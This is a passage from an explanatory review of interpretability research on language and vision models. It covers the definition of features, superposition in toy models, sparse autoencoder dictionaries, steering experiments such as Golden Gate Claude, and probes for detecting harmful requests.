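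In one test, researchers asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The "Soccer" direction was strongly active just before the model answered "Soccer". When the researchers swapped the activity along this direction with the activity along the "Rugby" direction, the model answered "Rugby". They acknowledged that some effect of this kind was expected, because they had chosen the directions for their influence on output words.

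In a second, more informative comparison, the team used a version of the difference of means to compute directions for many concepts. They recorded the stream after the request "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each direction into a part made of at most 16 of the Jacobian lens directions and a remainder. The first part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the direction's variance. Yet with both changes scaled to the same size, swapping the first part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder.

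Most of a direction found by averaging may therefore contribute almost nothing to a particular effect, though that part might still matter for something other than naming the concept. This weakens the idea that a concept has one direction, since the single direction here contained two parts with very different effects.

The Jacobian lens directions also account for only part of the residual stream. Combinations of up to about 25 of them make up at most 10% of its variance. The directions cover only concepts that have a single token, and their readings are mostly uninterpretable in the first third of the layers.

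Guda (2026) scrambled sets of directions in the residual streams of ten models as they continued a text. All of these directions were perpendicular to the direction of the token the model was about to predict. Scrambling the directions along which the stream varied most changed the text by about the first token on average, while scrambling random directions took about 23 tokens to change it. The result comes from a single-author preprint, and its interpretation is uncertain because scrambling high-variance directions disturbs more of the stream's activity than scrambling the same number of random ones.

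### What directions give up

Unlike neurons, directions don't come in a finite list that a researcher can inspect one by one. Inspecting neurons this way led the OpenAI team to high-low frequency detectors, which it had not expected. To find a direction with a difference of means or a probe, a researcher must first choose a property and collect examples of it. These methods can show where a model represents French, but they cannot reveal a property that nobody has thought to look for. Two researchers who use different examples of French will also get somewhat different directions.

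The Jacobian lens provides a list of directions, but the list comes from the vocabulary, with one direction per token. Because there are more tokens than dimensions, many combinations of these directions give the same activation vector, so the method needs an added rule that favours combinations of only a few directions.

A complete list of feature directions could be very long. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the claim that features are represented linearly from the claim that a linear readout can recover them. Even if both are true, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, because features can be stored in directions that are only nearly perpendicular (superposition).

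## The 2022 definition, a feature as what a larger network would give a neuron

Counting the features in a layer requires a definition of a feature. Elhage, Olah and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, tried to give one in *Toy Models of Superposition*, published in September 2022. They used "feature" for the properties that neurons and word-vector directions seemed to respond to, from curves to famous people. They found it hard to define the term in a way that covered all of these, and considered three working definitions.

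### Three working definitions

The broadest definition counts any function of the input as a feature, which is how the 2020 glossary entry begins. If one function returns 1 for pictures of cats and another returns 1 for pictures of cars, their sum and difference are also functions of the input, so they would be features too. Elhage and colleagues objected that cat and car seem to be features, while "cat + car" and "cat − car" seem to be mixtures of them. The features they had in mind also seemed to form reliably in different models, and there is no reason to expect that of an arbitrary function.

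A narrower definition counts only properties that people can understand. The team objected that a network may rely on something nobody understands yet. For example, AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, might discover an important chemical structure that chemists do not yet understand. Under this definition, the structure would become a feature only once chemists understood it, even though the network had not changed. Gurnee and colleagues nevertheless used a definition of this kind in 2023.

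The team adopted a definition that depends on neurons, in which a feature is a property of the input that "a sufficiently large neural network will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing." Curves qualify because curve detectors appear in a range of vision models above some minimum size. Cat faces, which share InceptionV1's neuron 4e:55 with the fronts of cars, would also qualify if a larger network gave them their own neuron.

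Elhage and colleagues admitted that this definition is "slightly circular". It depends on a network "dedicating" a neuron to a property, but a neuron that fires for cats and cars is dedicated to the property "cat or car" unless we already know that this is two properties. We therefore need some idea of what one feature is before we can tell whether a neuron has only one.

The word "reliably" helps a little to rule out mixtures. If one network mixes cats with cars and another mixes cats with trees, neither mixture recurs, so neither is a feature. But the team's own experiments suggest that mixtures can recur, because mixing depends on which features occur together in the data. Their small networks tended to use opposite directions to store features that never appeared together. If cats and cars rarely appear in the same photograph, many networks might mix them, and the definition then relies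 on a larger network having enough neurons to separate them. The team said they were not overly attached to the definition and thought it important not to settle on one too early.

### The toy model

The larger network in the definition is imaginary, so the team invented its activations. Each input to their toy model is a list *x* of *n* numbers, each standing for one neuron in the larger network and therefore one feature. A feature is 0 with probability *S*, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. Real features seem to be sparse too. For example, a feature for Martin Luther King would usually be 0, since most tokens do not refer to him.

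The model has to compress the *n* features into a shorter list *h* of *m* numbers and then rebuild them:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix *W* is the direction in which the model stores one feature. *Wᵀh* gives the reading of *h* along each direction, and *b* adds a constant to each reading. The blog post *Thoughts on Toy Models of Superposition* points out that *Wᵀ* would recover every feature exactly if the directions were perpendicular and had length 1. *Wᵀ* is therefore a sensible choice when the directions are nearly perpendicular.

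Training adjusts *W* and *b* to reduce the squared error, weighted by the importance *Iᵢ* of each feature:

L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

In one experiment, the model had to represent five features of different importance in only two dimensions. When the features were dense (*S* = 0), it stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and did not store the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions.

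Suppose the first pair of features has directions (1, 0) and (−1, 0). If the first feature is 0.8 and all other features are 0, then *h* is (0.8, 0). The readings for the pair are 0.8 and −0.8, and the ReLU turns the second into 0, so the model recovers both features exactly. If the second feature is instead 0.5, *h* is (0.3, 0), and the model outputs 0.3 and 0 for the pair. Both values are 0.5 too low.

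Whether the pair is worthwhile depends on how often both features are active. Let *p* be the probability that a feature is active, and suppose the two features are equally important and *b* is 0. When both are active, each error equals the smaller of the two values, so the expected loss is *p*²/3. If the model instead stored only the first feature and always output the mean for the second, the expected loss would be the second feature's variance, *p*/3 − *p*²/4. For dense features (*p* = 1), the expected loss is 0.33 with the pair and 0.08 with the single feature. At 80% sparsity (*p* = 0.2), it is 0.013 with the pair and 0.057 with the single feature.

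At 90% sparsity, the model stored all five features in directions that form a pentagon. In a regular pentagon, a feature with a value of 1 also produces readings of about 0.31 along the two neighbouring directions and −0.81 along the other two. Elhage and colleagues call these unwanted readings interference. The ReLU removes the negative interference, and a slightly negative *b* reduces the positive interference. Without the ReLU, negative interference would count as an error too, and the model would never store more features than it has dimensions.

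The team uses "superposition" to mean storing more features than there are dimensions. They suggested that real networks may use superposition to noisily simulate larger, sparser networks. This is why the definition refers to a larger network. If they are right, the larger network's neurons are the features that the smaller one has compressed.

### Four properties of a representation

The team also listed four properties that a network's activations may have, each stricter than the one before.

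Activations are decomposable if researchers can describe them in terms of features whose meanings do not depend on one another. For example, a network might see four shapes in four colours. If each colour means the same thing whatever the shape, and each shape whatever the colour, a researcher has to learn eight meanings instead of as many as 16. The team considered decomposability the most important property, because without it nobody could understand a large network one part at a time.

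A network's representations are linear if each feature has a direction and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. A network could in principle store separate features in other ways. For example, it could pack 0.73 and 0.4 into the single number 0.74, where the first decimal digit gives the first value roughly and the remainder, multiplied by ten, gives the second. "Toy Models of Superposition" considers it unlikely that networks do this much, because most of their computation is linear and they would have to unpack the number before using it.

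If a linear representation is in superposition, the activations alone do not determine the features. In the example above, *h* = (0.3, 0) could mean that the first feature is 0.3 and the second is 0, or that the first is 0.8 and the second is 0.5. The first reading is more likely only if we assume that features are sparse.

The strictest property is axis alignment, meaning that each feature's direction corresponds to a single neuron. This requires a privileged basis, which the residual stream lacks. Elhage and colleagues expected decomposability and linearity to be widespread, but the absence of superposition and alignment with neurons to occur only sometimes. The 2020 work on curve detectors had relied on all four properties.

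### Applying the definition to a real model

To test whether a property is a feature, a researcher would have to train larger and larger networks and check each one for a neuron that represents only that property. The property would count as a feature if such a neuron kept appearing, but the researcher would learn very little from finding none, because a larger network might have one. The check is difficult even for a single network, as the French neuron showed.

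Elhage and colleagues acknowledged much of this in a footnote. Their results suggested that even arbitrarily large models can have a large fraction of their features in superposition. They still expected any particular feature to get its own neuron eventually, as long as features differ in importance. But in an experiment with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubled the number of features the model learned and gave the existing ones no more room. They called the definition "unhelpful" for features that researchers have only hypothesised or seen in superposition, which they described as much more common. Researchers also need a definition most for these features.

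Gurnee and colleagues came closest to applying the definition when they compared more than 100 properties across seven Pythia models. Programming languages and facts about people tended to need fewer neurons in larger models, and some of these properties got their own neuron only once the model was large enough. The definition predicts this pattern, but the results for parts of speech and compound words hardly changed with size.

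Other features seemed to split as models grew. For example, Gurnee and colleagues suggested that a small model might have one neuron for text in capital letters, while a larger one might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. The 2022 definition leaves unclear which of these are features. If a property counts as a feature when it has its own neuron at some model size, then capital letters and shouting both qualify. If it must have one at every size above some minimum, capital letters may not qualify, and shouting might not either, because a still larger network could split it again.

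### What the toy model shows about trained networks

*Toy Models of Superposition* put the features into its model by hand, because nobody has a list of a real network's true features to compare with. The experiment therefore cannot show that the definition picks out the right units. It does show that ordinary training can produce superposition, and that in this model superposition is a fact about how the network works, not just one way to interpret it. The paper also reports that networks trained to compute the absolute values of sparse features handled more features than they had neurons, so networks can use superposition to compute as well as to store features.

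One network in the absolute-value experiment is an awkward case for the definition. Its inputs were three features ranging from −1 to 1, and it had six neurons, enough to avoid superposition. A ReLU neuron cannot output a negative number, so the network learned two neurons for each feature, one for positive values and one for negative. Taken literally, the definition would imply that this network has six features, although the researchers put in three. Which properties get neurons evidently depends on the nonlinear function and the task as well as the data.

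Elhage and colleagues pointed out that their model fits several known observations of real networks. Clean and mixed neurons often appear in the same layer, and InceptionV1 has a larger share of mixed neurons in its later layers, where features such as floppy ears are rarer than edges. This fit is modest evidence, because researchers already knew about mixed neurons when the team designed the model, and Bricken and colleagues later showed by calculation that mixed neurons can form without superposition. Elhage's team thought superposition would probably generalise, but was much less sure about geometric patterns such as the pentagon.

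### What changed from 2020

In 2020, a feature was something a researcher could point to in a trained network, such as neuron 3b:379, even if people disagreed about what that neuron detected. Under the 2022 definition, whether something is a feature depends on whether a larger network would give it a neuron, and in most cases nobody has trained that network. The neurons of the network under study may therefore not be its basic units. Neurons now serve mainly as a standard for deciding what counts as one feature.

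The definition also changes the status of universality, the claim that similar features form in different networks. Olah and colleagues had treated this as a separate claim, with its own glossary entry for a "universal feature", and thought their research could survive if it was false. The word "reliably" makes recurrence across networks part of the definition of a feature, so a property that only one network represents would not be a feature, even if that network depended on it. Whether people can understand features remains an empirical question, as it was in 2020.

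*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) distinguishes two senses of "feature", the content a network represents, such as French text, and the vehicle that carries this content, such as a neuron or a direction. The 2022 definition treats a feature as content, a property of the input, but whether a property qualifies depends on the vehicles in a larger network. The definition does not provide a method for finding the vehicles in the network being studied.

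Elhage and colleagues suggested using sparse coding to find these features. They thought this might mean searching a large language model for a thousand or more times as many directions as it has neurons, without knowing in advance how many features to expect. Learned dictionaries were an attempt to do this.

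## Dictionary latents in a one-layer language model

The 2022 definition ties features to the neurons of a larger network that nobody has trained. A practical substitute is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train on the activation vectors of the layer under study. It is usually wider than that layer, and each of its hidden units is a latent, with its own direction and activation. In October 2023 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a small language model. Their work did the most to make latents the usual unit of study. They called the latents "features", as many later papers do.

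### A trial on invented data

Researchers first tested the method on synthetic data, so that they knew the correct directions in advance. In December 2022 Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge of the AI company Conjecture published such a test, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They drew 512 random directions in a space of 256 dimensions and made each data vector by adding up about five of them, with random strengths. An autoencoder trained only on the sums learned directions very close to the original 512. Autoencoders with dictionaries up to eight times larger than needed also recovered almost all of them.

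The autoencoder could reconstruct the sums accurately from the wrong directions. This happened when Sharkey's team made the sparsity penalty too weak. Other researchers repeated the experiment in *Conjecture's sparse coding in toy models* (2023).

The results were much less clear for a real language model, a six-layer transformer with 31 million parameters. Dictionaries of different sizes often learned quite different directions, and the signs that had pointed to the right dictionary size on the invented data were inconclusive. The team wondered whether a feature in a real network might be a spread of directions instead of a single one. Sharkey later thought it more likely that they hadn't trained the autoencoders for long enough.

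### How a sparse autoencoder works

An autoencoder learns to output a copy of its input. Bricken and colleagues used one that approximates each activation vector *x* by a fixed vector plus a weighted sum of directions:

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

The bias *b* is the same for every input, *dᵢ* is the direction of latent *i*, and *fᵢ(x)* is the activation of that latent on this input. The sum has the same form as the one that Olshausen and Field used for patches of photographs. They searched for the best coefficients separately for each patch, whereas the autoencoder computes all the activations in a single step, called the encoder:

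fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

Here *eᵢ* is a list of weights, one for each neuron, and *cᵢ* is a constant that acts as a threshold when it is negative. Training adjusts the bias, the directions, the weights and the constants to reduce this loss, averaged over many activation vectors:

L = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the squared error between *x* and the rebuilt vector *x̂*. The second is the L1 penalty, which grows with the total activation of the latents, and λ sets its weight, as in sparse coding. Every direction must have length 1. Otherwise training could double the length of a direction and halve the matching latent's activation, which would lower the penalty without changing the rebuilt vector.

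In an invented example, a layer has two neurons and a dictionary has three latents: one for curves with direction (0.6, 0.8), one for fur with direction (0.8, −0.6), and one for wheels with direction (−1, 0). The bias is (5, 3) and λ is 1. Each latent uses its own direction as its encoder weights and has a constant of −0.5. For one picture, the layer's activations are (9.6, 5.8).

Subtracting the bias leaves (4.6, 2.8). The three activations are then:

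curve: 0.6 × 4.6 + 0.8 × 2.8 − 0.5 = 4.5

fur: 0.8 × 4.6 − 0.6 × 2.8 − 0.5 = 1.5

wheel: −1 × 4.6 − 0.5 = −5.1, which the ReLU turns into 0

The rebuilt vector is (5, 3) + 4.5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 1.5 × (0.8, −0.6) = (8.9, 5.7). The two errors are 0.7 and 0.1, so the squared error is 0.5. The penalty is 4.5 + 1.5 = 6, and the loss is 0.5 + 6 = 6.5.

A picture with only a wheel of strength 4 would give the activations (1, 3), and the same steps would give 3.5 for the wheel latent and 0 for the other two. The two neurons can therefore represent three properties, which the autoencoder can separate as long as few of them occur together. If the picture also contained fur of strength 2, the wheel latent would be only 1.9 and the fur latent would stay at 0.

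The example also shows a flaw in the loss. If the constants were 0 instead of −0.5, the first picture's activations would be 5 and 2, and the autoencoder would rebuild the vector perfectly. But the penalty would be 7, making the loss higher than with the slightly wrong values. In a later comment on the Conjecture trial, Sharkey wrote that he expected the L1 penalty to make these autoencoders systematically underestimate activations.

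### Training on a one-layer transformer

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP layer of 512 neurons, trained on 100 billion tokens of the Pile, a public collection of text. Because no layers follow the MLP, a latent changes the scores of possible next tokens almost in proportion to its activation, so the team could read its effects from the weights. They acknowledged that this simplicity favours linear units and that their results might therefore carry over less well to deeper models.

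They collected activation vectors from 40 million passages of text and trained each autoencoder on about 8 billion of them. Some latents stopped firing during training, so at four points the team found these dead latents and reset each one to match an input that the autoencoder was rebuilding badly. They also let the encoder weights differ from the directions, unlike in the example above. Latents with similar directions had encoder weights that tilted away from each other, which helps the autoencoder tell them apart.

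The team tried several existing methods that search more thoroughly for the best combination of directions. They preferred the autoencoder because it could learn from billions of examples, and because they worried that a stronger method might recover features that the transformer itself cannot use. The autoencoder's encoder is built much like an MLP layer, so it should be about as good as the network at detecting a property.

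The dictionaries ranged from 512 latents to 131,072, or 256 per neuron. The team looked most closely at one with 4,096 latents, of which 168 never fired on a sample of 100 million tokens and another 292 fired on fewer than one token in a million. The team left both groups, about 11% of the dictionary, out of its later analyses.

"Towards Monosemanticity" describes an attempt to score dictionaries with a single number, based on how much information it takes to describe the activations. The score did not generally match the researchers' impression of which latents made sense, so they relied on several signs together, including how often latents fired, how accurately the autoencoder rebuilt the activations, and whether the latents seemed meaningful on inspection.

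### A latent for Arabic script

One of the dictionary's 4,096 latents fires on text in Arabic script, the script of Arabic, Farsi and Urdu. It suits a careful test because a program can recognise the script from its characters, so the researchers can label examples without relying on their own reading of them.

Bricken and colleagues first checked the latent's specificity, meaning how often Arabic script is present when the latent fires. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent is active. That share is 25% when the latent is barely active and 98% when its activation is above 5. The evidence for a single meaning is therefore strong for high activations and weak for low ones, as it was for the curve detector 3b:379. Bricken and colleagues argued that high activations matter more because they change the output more.

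The latent misses some instances of the script. Its correlation with the program's label was 0.74 over 40 million tokens. For example, it does not fire on the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", but another latent does. Several latents together represent the script, and the one the team studied is the most active.

The tests of the latent's effect are the most convincing, because the autoencoder learns only from the layer's activations, without information about the weights later applied to them. The researchers multiplied the latent's direction by those weights and found that it mainly raises the scores of Arabic characters. Subtracting the latent's contribution from the activations made the model worse at predicting Arabic text and better at predicting punctuation that other scripts share. The researchers also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the latent at its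 highest observed value while the model continued the text, and the continuation matched the latent's label.

A researcher who looked only at neurons would have missed the Arabic script latent. When the team checked every neuron's 20 strongest examples, they found Arabic script only once in total. The neuron whose activity best matched the latent's responds to a mixture of non-English languages. The latent's direction is spread across many neurons, 27 of which have weights of at least 0.1 in magnitude. The team also found a very similar latent in a second transformer trained from a different random starting point.

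The team chose this latent, and three others that it tested in the same way, because they were easy to check. For the other three, the correlations with a program's label were 0.80 for DNA sequences, 0.55 for Hebrew and 0.38 for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The researchers attributed the base64 figure mostly to their label, which was too broad and included strings that have their own latent. These four cases show that a dictionary can contain good units, but they provide little evidence about the other latents.

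### Ratings of typical latents

To assess typical latents, one member of the team, Adam Jermyn, scored 162 latents and neurons without being told which were which. He saw examples from the whole range of activations, not only the strongest. He gave each latent or neuron up to 14 points, based on how confident he was in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the inputs and the effects on the output. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, which meant that he could not guess what a typical neuron represented.

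This difference is very large, and a more careful study probably wouldn't reverse it. But it is based on one rater's scores. The rater was also an author, and latents and neurons look so different that he may often have been able to guess which he was scoring.

For a larger sample, the team had Anthropic's language model Claude explain each latent or neuron and then predict its activations from the explanation. Korznikov and colleagues later used a similar method for their neurons. Claude's predictions were considerably better for latents than for neurons. In another test, Claude used the same explanations to judge which tokens a unit makes more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

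A control experiment showed that the first of these automated tests can be misleading. The team shuffled the entries of each of the transformer's weight matrices, which destroyed what it had learned, and trained a dictionary on the shuffled model's activations. Many of its latents fired on a single token, such as "file". Claude could explain these easily, so the shuffled model's latents had a higher median score than the trained model's. The human ratings were higher for the trained model, and Claude's guesses about output tokens were no better than chance for the shuffled one.

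A latent can therefore be easy to explain because of patterns in the text, whether or not the network has learned anything. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reported that measures of autoencoder quality were broadly similar for random and trained transformers, across model sizes and layers. This undermines automated activation scores as evidence of what a network has learned. The tests of effects are stronger evidence, because they depend on weights that were not used to train the autoencoder, and shuffling those weights eliminated the agreement with the labels.

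### How much of the layer the latents recover

Bricken and colleagues measured how much the transformer's loss rises when the autoencoder's reconstructions replace the MLP layer's activations. With 4,096 latents, the loss rose 21% as much as it did when they set the whole layer to zero. The team described this as recovering 79% of the layer's contribution. The dictionary with 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%.

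Both figures probably make the dictionaries look better than they are. Setting a layer to zero is such a drastic change that almost any reasonable replacement does well by comparison. The team reported that a transformer trained from scratch with a small MLP layer could reach similarly high percentages. They also expected a long tail of rare features, with each further percentage point taking more latents than the last.

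Recovering 79% of the layer's contribution also does not mean understanding 79% of it, because the rebuilt vectors include the latents that nobody can explain and the weak activations that do not fit their latent's label. The team thought the figure measured something real, since individual latents such as the one for Arabic clearly affected predictions, but they considered it an open question how much of a model such an interpretation explains.

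### The parallel work on deeper models

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, reached similar conclusions at about the same time, in a project that Sharkey supervised. They mostly studied the residual streams of two Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. Training one of their autoencoders took less than an hour on a single graphics processor.

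They compared latents with the coordinates of the stream, random directions, and the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). GPT-4 wrote the descriptions, GPT-3.5 used them to predict activations, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and true activations. Latents scored far higher than the alternatives in the early layers, about the same as ICA by layer 4, and hardly better than the other methods in the final layer.

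Some latents were still hard to explain, despite the higher average. The first five latents in one dictionary scored 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19. GPT-4 described the second as "actions performed by a subject or object", but its negative score means that this description was worse than no description for predicting when the latent fires.

Cunningham and colleagues had better evidence that latents isolate causes. They gave the 410-million-parameter model sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which it should complete with "Bob". They then ran the model on the same sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", and copied the activations of selected latents from the second run into the first. They needed to change fewer latents than PCA directions to bring the model's predictions equally close to those for the second sentence. A dictionary they trained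 without a sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so it seems to come from sparsity and not just from having more directions.

Their dictionaries also lost much information. Replacing the stream in layer 2 of the smaller model with the rebuilt version raised its perplexity from 25 to 40, roughly as if the model had to choose among 40 equally likely tokens at each step instead of 25. The method worked less well on MLP layers, where so many latents died that some dictionaries had fewer live latents than the layer had neurons. Bricken and colleagues had reset dead latents, trained on far more data, and studied a much simpler model.

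### Features as the output of an optimizer

Bricken and colleagues presented latents as "better units of analysis than individual neurons", and their results support this for the model they studied. They left open whether models are "in some fundamental sense" composed of features or whether features are only a "convenient post-hoc description". They leaned slightly towards the first view because many of their latents had close counterparts in the second transformer.

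The 2020 claim lacked a rule for selecting directions. A sparse autoencoder supplies one, and it can find properties that no researcher chose in advance. One latent puzzled the team until they found that it responds to base64 strings that encode ordinary text, a distinction nobody had thought to look for.

The drawback, as with sparse coding, is that the units depend on the researcher's choices. In practice, a feature is whatever an optimizer returns for a given dictionary size, sparsity penalty λ and sample of text. Larger dictionaries often split one latent into several. When Cunningham and colleagues varied the penalty, they found a smooth trade-off between sparseness and accuracy, with no point at which the dictionary suddenly fitted well. They took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into sparse parts.

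The penalty can also favour units that the network does not use. In the example with three latents, reconstructing a furry curve exactly takes activations of 5 and 2, which add 7 to the penalty. A fourth latent pointing at (4.6, 2.8) could reconstruct the same vector with a single activation of about 5.4. If furry curves are common in the data, training may give them their own latent even if the network represents curves and fur separately.

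One of the larger dictionaries contained over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of text. Bricken and colleagues admitted that the penalty might favour sparseness too strongly, but thought that the transformer probably uses some of these combinations as units. A separate feature for "the" in physics would let it predict the next word more sharply than adding a general effect of "the" to a general effect of physics.

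Sharkey was more doubtful in his comment on the Conjecture trial, which he wrote after both papers had appeared. He thought sparse autoencoders find directions that can be separated in the activations, but these may not be the distinctions the network relies on. He also thought the latents were probably too fine-grained.

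## Dictionaries for large models and latents that replace a layer

Bricken's and Cunningham's teams had trained their dictionaries on small models, and nobody knew whether the method would work on much larger commercial models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) reported in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that it worked on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. OpenAI published a dictionary for GPT-4 about two weeks later.

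### Latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three sparse autoencoders on the residual stream halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. The dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

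One latent in the largest dictionary fires on the Golden Gate Bridge. Its strongest activations are almost all references to the bridge, while weaker ones include other bridges and tourist attractions. It had the highest average activation of any latent on the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages other than English. It also responds to photographs of the bridge, although the team trained the dictionary only on text.

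To test the latent's effect, the researchers held its activation at a chosen value while the model wrote a reply, a form of steering they call clamping. When they clamped it to ten times the highest activation they had observed, the model described itself as the bridge. The company let the public talk for 24 hours to a version steered this way. According to Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, it would suggest spending ten dollars on the bridge toll, and it wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day.

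The researchers had labelled the latent from the text that activates it, and it produced the effect the label predicts in conversations where it would normally be inactive. This is good evidence that later layers use the direction to represent the bridge. But ten times its maximum activation is far outside the model's normal range, so the demonstration gives little evidence about what the latent does in ordinary use.

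A smaller experiment is more informative about ordinary use. The team gave the model a sentence in which John says that he wants to be alone, followed by the words "John feels". They set each active latent to zero in turn and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for "sad" over "happy". Of the two latents with the largest effects, one responds to people wanting to be alone and the other to expressions of sadness, as expected if the model infers John's mood from what he says.

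Some latents respond to things that no single word indicates. One fires on a misspelled variable name in Python, C and Scheme, division by zero, and invalid function inputs, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. When the researchers clamped it to a high value, the model invented an error message for correct code. With a negative value, the model gave the output that faulty code would have produced without the bug.

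The dictionary also did better than a simple alternative. For a few concepts, the team subtracted the activations for examples without the concept from those for examples with it, using the same handful of examples that had led them to the latent. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions from the text that activated them, and most failed to steer the model as intended. With so few examples, the dictionary had an advantage in this comparison because it had already learned from a huge amount of text.

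### What the large dictionaries missed

About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary were dead, meaning they never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. The remaining 12 million or so did not cover all of the model's knowledge. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs and name dozens of streets in many of them, but the team found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs. They searched by giving the model the name of a concept, taking the five most active latents, and judging whether any of them was specifically about it. This search could have missed latents that ranked sixth or lower, though that probably doesn't explain all the gaps.

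The concepts without a latent were mostly rare. Chemical elements mentioned often in the training text almost always had a latent, while rarely mentioned elements did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had an even chance of having a latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than once in 12 million tokens. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

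The model can still represent a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that a latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. A concept without a latent may therefore be a gap in the dictionary or a combination of smaller units, which makes it harder to tell what is missing. The team thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features, and that finding them with existing methods would take much more computing power than training the model had.

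In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. Their autoencoder keeps a fixed number of the largest latent activations and sets the rest to zero, which avoids the systematic underestimates that an L1 penalty causes. With this and other changes, only 7% of the latents were dead.

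When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations at one layer with the rebuilt vectors, its loss rose to that of a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's computing power. The same dictionary scored 98.2% on the older measure, which compares this increase in loss with the increase from setting the whole layer to zero. The score is so high only because, as with the one-layer model, setting everything to zero is a very weak baseline.

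Gao and colleagues also checked whether latents matched known concepts, using 61 sets of text labelled for properties such as language and sentiment. For each property, they looked for the single latent that best predicted it. Latents did better than the stream's own coordinates, but they acknowledged that this test assumes researchers already know which features are natural. They also found that many latents, especially in GPT-4, still had activations that did not fit a single meaning.

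Othello-GPT allows a stricter check because researchers had already found directions that represent the state of its board. In a 2024 report that Templeton and colleagues cite, Robert Aizi found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9 of 180 board-state features. A dictionary can therefore miss directions that a linear probe finds easily.

### Curve detectors that the neuron study missed

In 2024 Liv Gorton applied sparse autoencoders to InceptionV1, where the circuits researchers had found ten curve detectors with two large gaps between their orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports latents that closely match the known neurons and others that respond to curves at several of the missing orientations. Gorton tested the latents on the same kind of synthetic curves Cammarata and colleagues used. Researchers who inspected one neuron at a time had missed the additional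 detectors because no single neuron corresponds to them.

The dictionary also split one of the "double curve" neurons into three latents. Two respond to one curve each, but the third still responds to both. Gorton suspected that this third latent was a mistake and trained two more dictionaries with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty rose, the double-curve latent's maximum activation fell and those of the single-curve latents grew. This supports reading the neuron as a mixture of two features, but it also means the strength of the double-curve latent depends on a setting the researcher chooses.

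Gorton called the work a very early report based on examples. It shows what makes the new detectors fire, but lacks the evidence from outgoing weights that Olah and colleagues had for the neurons. It also covered only one of mixed3b's parallel branches, which process patches of different sizes. When Gorton trained a dictionary on the whole layer, even the latents most concentrated on that branch had only about 80% of their weight there. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) gives examples of features that are also spread across layers.

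### Tests of usefulness

The steering demonstrations suggested that latents could give precise control over a model. Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes a more systematic test with 29 latents related to social bias and politics. Moderate steering left the model's general knowledge scores largely intact, but stronger steering lowered them sharply. Some effects of moderate steering were as expected. For example, strengthening a latent for anti-abortion views made the model choose anti-abortion answers more often.

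Other effects were hard to predict from the text that activates a latent. Increasing the "gender bias awareness" latent raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. The anti-abortion latent changed answers about immigration by about 22%, while a latent specifically about immigration changed them by about 4%. Anthropic concluded that there is no inherent reason for a latent's effects on the output to match the contexts in which it fires. Two of the four questions are therefore separate, because a latent can have one meaning, judged by what activates it, and a much broader effect.

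In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues similarly found that clamping latents for refusal made a model reject more unsafe requests but lowered its scores on factual recall and reasoning.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a more damaging result in March 2025. The team trained probes to detect harmful intent in users' requests, and tested them on kinds of request absent from the training examples as well as familiar ones. A linear probe on the model's activations did almost perfectly. Probes on dictionary latents did worse on the unfamiliar requests, even after the team trained new dictionaries on chat data. A linear probe on the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations also did worse than one on the originals, so the dictionary had probably lost information that mattered for the task. The team lowered the priority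 of its research on sparse autoencoders.

This test favoured probes, because the researchers knew what they were looking for and had labelled examples of it. Still, if latents were the model's basic units, a few of them should have been enough to detect a concept as important as harmful intent. So the result is some evidence against latents as basic units, as well as evidence against using them as detectors.

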